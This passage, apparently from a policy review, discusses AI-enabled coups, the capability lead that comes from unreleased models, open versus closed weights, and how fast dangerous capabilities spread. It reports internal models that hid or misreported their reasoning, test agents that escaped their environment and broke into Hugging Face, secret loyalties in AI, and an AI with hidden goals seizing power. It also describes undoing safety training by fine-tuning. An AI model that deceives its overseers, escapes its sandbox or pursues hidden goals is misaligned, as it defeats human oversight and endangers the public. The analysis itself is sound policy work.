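7. The new ruler replaces human allies with AI, so that nobody can later withdraw their support. This is how a coup could lead to lock-in.

The best chances to stop the plot come early, when it's hardest to recognise. A company could take the first two steps for ordinary business reasons, and most companies that did would go no further. Early safeguards therefore have to apply to everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong.

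A head of state could skip much of this. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a government centralises AI development, and only the president and a few senior officials can use its best hacking capabilities. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the country's own military robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Spreading command of the weapons among many officers would make this harder, as would giving the legislature its own access to the AI.

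Amodei similarly fears that autonomous weapons will have too few "fingers on the button". He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for AI companies, because it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. Companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Such promises would make a breach easier to recognise, but somebody outside the company would still have to notice it.

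### How a few months' lead could become a large one

A company that is a few months ahead normally has a slightly better product, but this changes if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates this research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a company that got there four months before its nearest rival would by then be ahead by about the difference between GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, and ChatGPT.

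The same arithmetic applies to the delay between a model's internal use and its release. Multiplying the delay by the pace of progress gives a rough measure of the capability gap, in months of progress at the old rate:

gap = delay × pace

If AI progress speeds up, the public could fall further behind those with exclusive access even if the delay before public release stays the same. At the old pace, a three-month delay leaves the public three months of progress behind. The same delay equals about six months of old-pace progress if the pace has doubled, and 27 months if it is nine times as fast.

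This does not make the leader's advantage permanent. If a rival automates its own research four months later and progresses just as fast, it will reach the leader's current level four months from now. The leader would have to use those months to extend the lead, for example by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Amodei also worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch.

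### What outsiders know about the gap

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered three unreleased models, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the first in July, so by early November it had been internal for at least three months.

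METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, which humans were still directing.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the tests cover tasks with easily checked answers, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these quick answers to informal polls very weak evidence.

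People who see only the released models could miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models rule this out. Even METR's readers have to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

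Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans, by the time it reaches the threshold, to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. This monitoring could help against a secret loyalty, provided it also covers the people at the top.

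*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes a wider gap, though less precisely. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or sometimes impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new models. One option, also described in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to give outsiders only limited products for business, science and mathematics.

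OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article gives no measure of how far ahead the models are. But some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

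The article exists because employees knew about the models and were willing to talk. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. If AI replaced most of those employees, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about internal models.

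### The case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against developing AGI in secret. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected companies to lengthen this delay as the stakes rose because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a shutdown. Anthropic's July model fits the lower end of his range.

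Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House, partly for protection. A president who had already approved the project would be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Few people would be able to notice if the AI was unsafe, and even a safe AI would give the same small group unprecedented power.

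Kokotajlo doesn't assume these people are villains. They might worry, for example, that if they gave up power they would face trial for reckless decisions they had made, and ask their AI how to avoid that. He used to think the best protection was for good people to get the most capable AI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted.

He had also opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he came to believe they would race about as hard anyway. His analogy is the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The analogy fits governments with spies better than it fits smaller companies, which might learn a great deal from a published result. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions.

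As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish what their models can do but not the weights. Companies would post their best internal scores, explain in public why they consider the models safe, and let employees criticise that explanation freely. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. He says he isn't confident in these particular policies. METR's assessment achieved a small part of this, with one outside team and a heavily redacted report.

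Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay before public release to grow because preparing a model for the public takes work that doesn't help internal research, and because each release could provoke a backlash over jobs. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public throughout that period. This would stop a company from building several generations in secret, each with the help of the last.

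However, the rule would leave some of the most worrying differences in access. Patel accepts safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research. The company would still have the unrestricted version. Everyone else would know roughly how capable the model was, which is valuable, but would lack the same abilities in the areas that matter most for a coup.

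### Would it work?

No one has carried out a coup of this kind. The evidence consists of past coups, researchers' scenarios, and measurements of what AI can do, and none of it gives a probability. The full scenario needs a large lead, AI that a plotter can rely on, and weak resistance.

A large lead may never develop. In the data that Davidson and colleagues cite, four groups trained near-frontier models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy developers could often match a frontier model within a year or two. Theft could close the gap even faster. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI companies have told him that China could probably take whatever it really wanted. Davidson and colleagues think rising costs, faster research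 and government centralisation are stronger forces and will reduce the number of leading developers.

A plotter only needs to be ahead of the soldiers, officials and auditors who might intervene, and a rival's equally strong model helps them only if the rival shares it. But the plot in the numbered list would take years, because armies take that long to buy and deploy weapons. In that time, other developers could catch up and inspect the older systems with better tools. A lead of a few months would probably be too short unless AI also made procurement much faster.

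A plotter would also need the AI to be reliable, because a secret loyalty has to stay hidden for years and then work the first time. The plotter could not easily rely on models that cheat on tests and misreport their reasoning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue that the tasks AI can complete in messy real projects are much shorter than influential forecasts imply. A coup would be very messy, but an overconfident leader might still try one, and a failed coup can be bloody. If the AI had hidden goals of its own, the coup might succeed at first, until the AI took power from the leader it appeared to serve.

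The strongest doubts are about whether a coup could overcome resistance. Ghana and Dahomey had both already been through several coups, so they are weak evidence of what a few dozen armed people could achieve in a stable democracy. Armies still consist mostly of humans, who could refuse orders. A company that wanted its own force would need factories, land and suppliers, all of which are hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI and robots could eventually handle design and manufacturing without human workers who might talk, but this requires a far more automated economy than any country has today.

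Other countries might also intervene, perhaps with nuclear threats. Amodei doubts that this would be enough, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect launches. That argument is speculative, but he also argues, more convincingly, that there might never be a clear moment to retaliate against a takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda.

This is also true within a country, and it makes gradual takeover by a head of state the most plausible version. A leader could replace reluctant civil servants with AI, use it to monitor opponents, and have it draft a legal justification for each step, all without a robot army or AI secretly loyal to them. The AI could make many mistakes without ruining the plan. Much of this might be possible with AI that anyone can buy. Exclusive access would make things worse by leaving the courts, the opposition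 and the press with weaker tools than the leader they are supposed to check.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different access rules for different abilities. They would make AI help with strategy and general intellectual work available to the public wherever possible, because they think it is unlikely to enable a catastrophe. People securing critical systems would get the strongest hacking abilities first, and access would widen once those systems were safe. Weapons research would stay restricted, and both the legislature and the executive would supervise it. When an ability is too dangerous to make public, auditors, legislators from more than one party and other trusted outsiders would get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives, or at least be able to see how those leaders use it.

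## Would releasing the models to everyone prevent concentration?

If auditors and legislators get the same AI as the leaders they supervise, somebody still has to decide which outsiders to trust. Publishing the weights would make that decision unnecessary, and nobody could later withdraw the model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made an early case for releasing models to everyone in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposed plans to license the developers of powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands such a guarantee can get it only by limiting the public to a narrow, filtered service, while the few companies that built the full model keep it. If AI becomes very powerful, those companies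 gain an enormous advantage over everyone, including the regulator. Other companies and governments then buy, bribe or steal their way to the same position, so the model still spreads, but it reaches the rich and the unscrupulous first. Howard would rather give it to everybody, because he expects most people to use it to create and to protect. The law would control risky uses and guard sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

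### What a published model offers that a service cannot

A model on a user's own machine changes only when the user changes it, but a company that provides AI as a service can change it without telling anyone. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that let one of its products silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

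An open-weight model run on the user's own device is also private. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who has trained activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that a dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves a record on a company's servers, which a government can request and a spy can steal. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

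Many governments face a similar choice between a published model and dependence on a foreign company. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, only 30 of which had the chips that AI needs. A country without those chips can still download a smaller model and adapt it. Gomes argues that if richer countries restrict such models and offer no alternative, demand will move to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American authorities broke it up. That case shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger, since they may stop many more people than they push towards smugglers and unsupervised providers.

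Outsiders can also study a published model for as long as they like, without telling its developer what they are looking for. That could help them find a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues fear. But they would be examining the public version and could not know whether the army or the chief executive was using the same one.

### Why release is final

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show that a developer can't withdraw a model after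 publishing its weights.

The developer also gives up most of its safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. People have done this to thousands of published text models. Researchers have designed training methods to resist it, but when other teams attacked the resulting models, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. Licence terms add little protection because people who would misuse a model are unlikely to obey them.

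Defenders of openness reply that safety training can also be removed from closed models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to undo the safety training of one of its models with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that learns of such a problem can screen what customers submit or close the service, while the developer of a published model can do neither.

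### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove any refusal, a developer might instead publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. It compares models trained on a full set of proteins with models trained on a set without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

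Filtering worked roughly as intended. The filtered models were worse at modelling viral proteins and about as good with all the others, and the difference grew with model size. In a test of predicting how mutations would affect a protein, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones from the smallest size to the largest on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. However, most of the loss in performance was on one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference on some other families.

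The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for no more than about $80 in computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering of a medium-sized language model in an earlier experiment would cost less than $100. Both figures apply to someone who already has suitable data and knows how to use it, and nobody has measured how many potential attackers those requirements would stop.

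In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To measure the protection, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For models with about 1 billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens (fragments of words) of medical text with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added steps. That is a twentyfold increase, compared with threefold in the smallest model they tested.

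The ratio is more impressive than the amount, because the model was originally trained on roughly 20 billion tokens and an attacker could undo the protection with about one ten-thousandth as many. If the ratio kept rising with model size, the method might eventually become a serious obstacle to attackers, but the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than any frontier model.

A model can also use facts it didn't learn in training. Casper and colleagues describe a language model that knew nothing about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because attacking a network takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

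Another approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can remove before publication. Maiwald and colleagues note that this yields two models from one training run, a reduced version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. This could protect well against terrorists, but whoever holds the complete version would have exclusive access to the dangerous abilities. The more thoroughly the developer removes those abilities from the public version, the less it helps anyone else keep up.

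### More defenders and more attackers

The alternative is to publish the complete model and trust defenders to make better use of it than attackers. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that hoping that an absolute power will be benevolent has never led to safe outcomes.

A recent example supports his view. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports software executive Philip Rathle's view that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to frontier models that were capable enough. A rule meant to keep hacking tools from criminals can leave their victims without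 the same tools. Approving defenders in advance would help only those who knew they were likely targets.

David Wroe, a security analyst, answers Zuckerberg in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear powers could deter each other, and he sees no reason to expect a stable balance among 8.3 billion people. Even if a balance emerged, great destruction might come first. He also notes that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from the strategy.

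That exemption covers the most important case. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that capable models might let attackers quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His assumption about materials is disputable, but if it became true, a million well-meaning users with the same model could not make vaccines faster than factories and clinical trials allowed. Defenders have a better chance in software, where repairs are quicker.

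### Equal weights, unequal power

Even if releasing the models to everyone were safe, it would leave large differences in power, because running a model takes chips and some organizations have far more of them than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that each running copy needs eight chips. A university with 80 chips can run 10 copies, and a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. If both use their copies as researchers, the company does 10,000 times as much research. It can put part of that research into building a better model, so it will soon be ahead of the university even though both started with the same weights.

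Computing power is distributed very unequally. According to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China has about 15%. If every country ran the same model on those machines, the United States could run five times as many copies as China and more than seven times as many as all the remaining countries combined. Several companies share the American computing power, which limits what any one of them could do, but a government that took control of those companies would have all of it.

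The best reply is that people can often check power with far less AI than the powerful have. A court needs one sound analysis of a decree, and ten thousand more would add little. A newspaper could search leaked documents with a few copies of a model. This is right, and it's a strong reason to want many people to have good models. Unfortunately, a terrorist who wants help planning a single attack also needs only a few copies, while having many chips matters most to someone who wants to run an army, a surveillance system or a research programme. Releasing the models therefore spreads the abilities needed for "misuse for destruction" more evenly than those needed for "misuse for seizing power".

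Developers may also never release their strongest models openly. In October 2026, the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, and by one common estimate the best open models are about four months behind. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published, but its developer can decide not to publish the next one. Meta built its reputation among programmers on open models, then turned to proprietary ones. But *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, by Griffin and Wagner, reports that Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, and said it would also release a version of its more powerful Muse Spark.

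Commercial interests affect both sides. Nvidia, which led the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* notes that Meta, which earns its money from advertising, loses little by giving models away. Companies that sell access to closed models gain from suspicion of open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they make voluntary publication an unreliable check on the companies that decide whether to publish.

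A law could require every developer to publish the weights of its best models. To stop any developer from gaining a secret lead, the law would have to cover internal models as soon as they finished training, and developers would have less reason to spend billions on models their rivals would get for free. The law would also give everyone the abilities that testers have so far measured with safeguards switched off. It would not bind foreign governments. If China trained a model in secret and gave it only to its army and security services, as Amodei fears, publishing models elsewhere would not reveal it.

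Konwinski's proposal avoids some of these problems. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons where scientists can reach the frontier without joining a private company. It would have public and philanthropic funding, its own frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, so the proposal addresses access to chips as well as weights. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would serve more as a source of independent expertise and a fallback than as an equal rival.

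### Openness by degrees

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of open-source software, as Nvidia does in its July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Seger, Dreksler and colleagues explained why the comparison might fail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). When users find a flaw in ordinary software, somebody can usually repair it. Flaws in an AI model take more time and money to understand, often have no simple repair, and persist in every copy whose owner ignores the update, as a malicious owner has good reason to do.

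"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" concludes that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and proposes other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could allow outside scrutiny by giving auditors and researchers deep access to a model without letting them take the weights away. They could speed up progress by releasing models in stages and organising secure collaborations. They could also widen control by giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI. These substitutes work best for scrutiny. They are weakest for control because whoever grants access can usually revoke it, and much of the benefit of open weights is not depending on that party.

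*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a more formal version. Developers would earn each degree of openness by showing that the model is safe, even if people fine-tune it. Most models would remain open to all. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value might be available only to verified researchers, as some medical databases are, or stay in a protected environment where people could experiment without obtaining the weights. National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

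The proposal needs a standard that all developers share, because one careless developer can undo the others' restraint. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a model that scored higher on general tests. They acknowledge that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Plan A, a proposal for the whole transition, would go further and ban new advanced open-weight models.

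Howard objects that a board that decides who may publish or build the most powerful technology could itself become the most powerful group in the world, and this objection applies to all such schemes. Wroe answers that elected governments can regulate under public control, and that almost nobody proposes unlimited access for rulers and none for citizens. That answer is persuasive where courts and elections work, but it doesn't help Gladstein's dissident, whose government would be the regulator.

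Gomes tries to avoid this problem by controlling the hardware instead of the weights. People could download models freely, while special chips would record or limit what large installations did with them. Howard had argued that such rules would eventually have to cover personal computers, since people can combine them over the internet to train models. He is probably right that controlling small models on laptops would be intolerable. But the uses of AI that matter most for seizing power need large data centres, which are easier to inspect than homes.

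### Weights, research and public knowledge

Open weights protect people most against a company that might cut them off, watch them or quietly change the model they use, and against a government that could force the company to do so. They protect people much less against a ruler who controls most of the chips, or a developer with a better model in reserve. They also make terrorism harder to prevent. So there is a good case for publishing models without catastrophic abilities, including models well behind the frontier, but a weak case for publishing a model that could substantially help someone start a pandemic.

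Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee open research. Users of Muse Glimmer can download and alter the model but do not get everything that went into making it. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight developer, OpenAI, that reported testing, before release, what its model could do after malicious fine-tuning. They want developers to be open about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Sharing research on safeguards carries little risk and lets outsiders find where those safeguards fail. Sharing methods for building stronger models is less clearly helpful, because the organisations with the most chips can make the most use of them.

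The public can learn what models can do without having their weights or training methods. The disclosures that Kokotajlo proposes would reveal what a company's internal models can do, which publishing last year's weights would not. A report that a model can take over a company's network is far less useful to a criminal than the model itself. Legislators who read the report could open an inquiry or demand access before the developer used the model to build its successor.

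## How long can a dangerous capability be held back, and what can be done in that time?

A developer that keeps its weights secret can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it. By October 2026 anyone could download GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The delay limits how long a restriction can keep a capability from terrorists, and it is also roughly how long a few organisations have that capability to themselves.

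### How a capability spreads

The steadiest cause of AI capabilities spreading is the falling cost of training. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to cheaper computing and to better training methods, which need fewer calculations for the same result.

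Developers used to publish those methods. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows rivals but doesn't stop them, because employees change jobs, details leak, and other researchers discover the same improvements themselves.

A rival can also copy a model through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Many people think this explains much of the progress of Chinese AI companies, though several of the companies deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and that American developers now obscure their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder. Developers are unlikely to prevent distillation completely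 while they sell access to their models, because someone collecting answers for training can look much like an ordinary heavy user.

Stealing access to a model on a company's server gives thieves less than stealing the weights, which hands them the whole capability at once, because the company can cut off their access. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Anthropic's withheld model, Mythos Preview, through an outside vendor, partly by guessing its online location. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* notes that Anthropic was investigating and that nobody had yet verified the report. If the report was right, a restriction to trusted partners failed within weeks, although the group apparently only wanted to play with new models.

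### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the effect of falling costs with a simple model. A developer spends an amount i on training. The price of hardware determines how many calculations this buys, written f_h(i), and the quality of the training methods, f_a, determines how much performance p those calculations produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. It lets the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

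Suppose AI systems become able to plan attacks on power grids once they pass a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually a hobbyist. But by the time the medium-sized company reaches it, the biggest spender may have found something more dangerous. The model therefore predicts that destructive abilities will spread and that the leaders will still have abilities nobody else has.

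The basic model assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone shares the same methods. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending fastest and keep their best methods secret, so their lead is bigger than the model implies. Published and stolen weights reduce that lead.

A lead can also stop mattering once performance on a task nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. If advice on making a particular pathogen has a similar ceiling, a model that reaches it will be about as dangerous as any later one, and the leaders' better models may not help much with defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of toxicity might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. A lead matters more in direct contests such as financial trading, where a slightly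 faster program can take most of the profit. Attacking and defending computer networks is probably closer to trading, which gives defenders with better models a real advantage.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even enormous spending will eventually buy only a small advantage. They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a 1.4-fold improvement each year) and better methods (2.8-fold). Performance is measured by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text and depends on the amount of computation C:

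loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation removes the 1.7. Ten times as much computation removes only about 30% of the rest, so each further improvement takes much more computation than the one before. With these figures, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer.

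The calculation assumes that both developers get better methods at the same time. That fits poorly with METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, because the company can keep the resulting methods to itself. The calculation also relies on loss, which measures how well a model imitates a fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, or in contests between opponents. In their real-world data, the best models at a fixed low price had quickly approached the best models overall, but for models of a fixed size the gap seemed constant or growing.

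A small difference in skill can also matter a great deal in a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only 36% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues likewise calculate that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row. Cheap models might therefore take longer to become capable of an attack with many difficult steps than their scores on single questions suggest.

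Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when regulators have only a few developers to supervise and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They warn that small groups can also use this period to accumulate power.

### The measured delay

Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had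 tested, about eight months behind. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly equal to current American ones.

The disagreement comes partly from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to new tasks, which attacks would usually be.

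The newest figures also differ. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a December analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of a Claude model released 64 days before it. Most of the open models he examined were two to six months behind. Tom's Hardware, using a different index, reported in November that Kimi K3.1 Pro was far behind the leading Claude model. It suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers resist distillation.

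Many people who can download a model can't run it. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. In a September comparison by Mozilla, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A well-funded group might therefore wait about half a year for a given capability, and a person with a home computer up to a year, though that person could also rent bigger machines.

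These delays are measured from a closed model's public release, so they exclude the months of internal use before it. Defenders gain nothing from those months unless the developer tells them what is coming.

A country's lead over its rivals also limits how long it can hold a capability back alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI policy researcher Zilan Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, a country can justify postponing a slowdown forever.

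### What a 13-fold yearly fall in cost means

Once some model can do a task, the price of having AI do it drops quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $1 million today and follows that trend, its cost after t years is:

$1,000,000 / 13^t

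The cost would be about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $460 after three. By then, almost anyone could afford a task that only a large organisation can afford today.

The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye find that they fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. After three years, the million-dollar task would cost about $2,900 at the slowest of these rates and $150 at the fastest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The decline also slows, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score to 4.7-fold two years later.

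The cost of a dangerous task may not fall at the same rate. A computer can check benchmark answers at once, but an attacker has no answer key and may need weeks to discover a mistake. AI may also be only part of the expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack needs $1 million worth of AI work and $200,000 worth of laboratory equipment and materials. If the cost of the AI work falls 13-fold each year, after three years it will have fallen about 2,200-fold, to $460, but the attack will still cost over $200,000, a sixfold fall in the total.

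Some tasks also get harder over time. A hacker breaking into a bank has to beat its current defences, so the skill needed rises as the bank improves them. But the cost of reaching a given level of skill could fall faster than any benchmark suggests, for example if somebody found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner bases her strategy on this combination of delay and falling cost. She separates rules about the frontier, which apply to the most advanced models at any given time, from rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models will probably keep needing huge data centres, so regulators can find them. A fixed capability needs less computing every year, so a rule against it has to cover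 more and more people.

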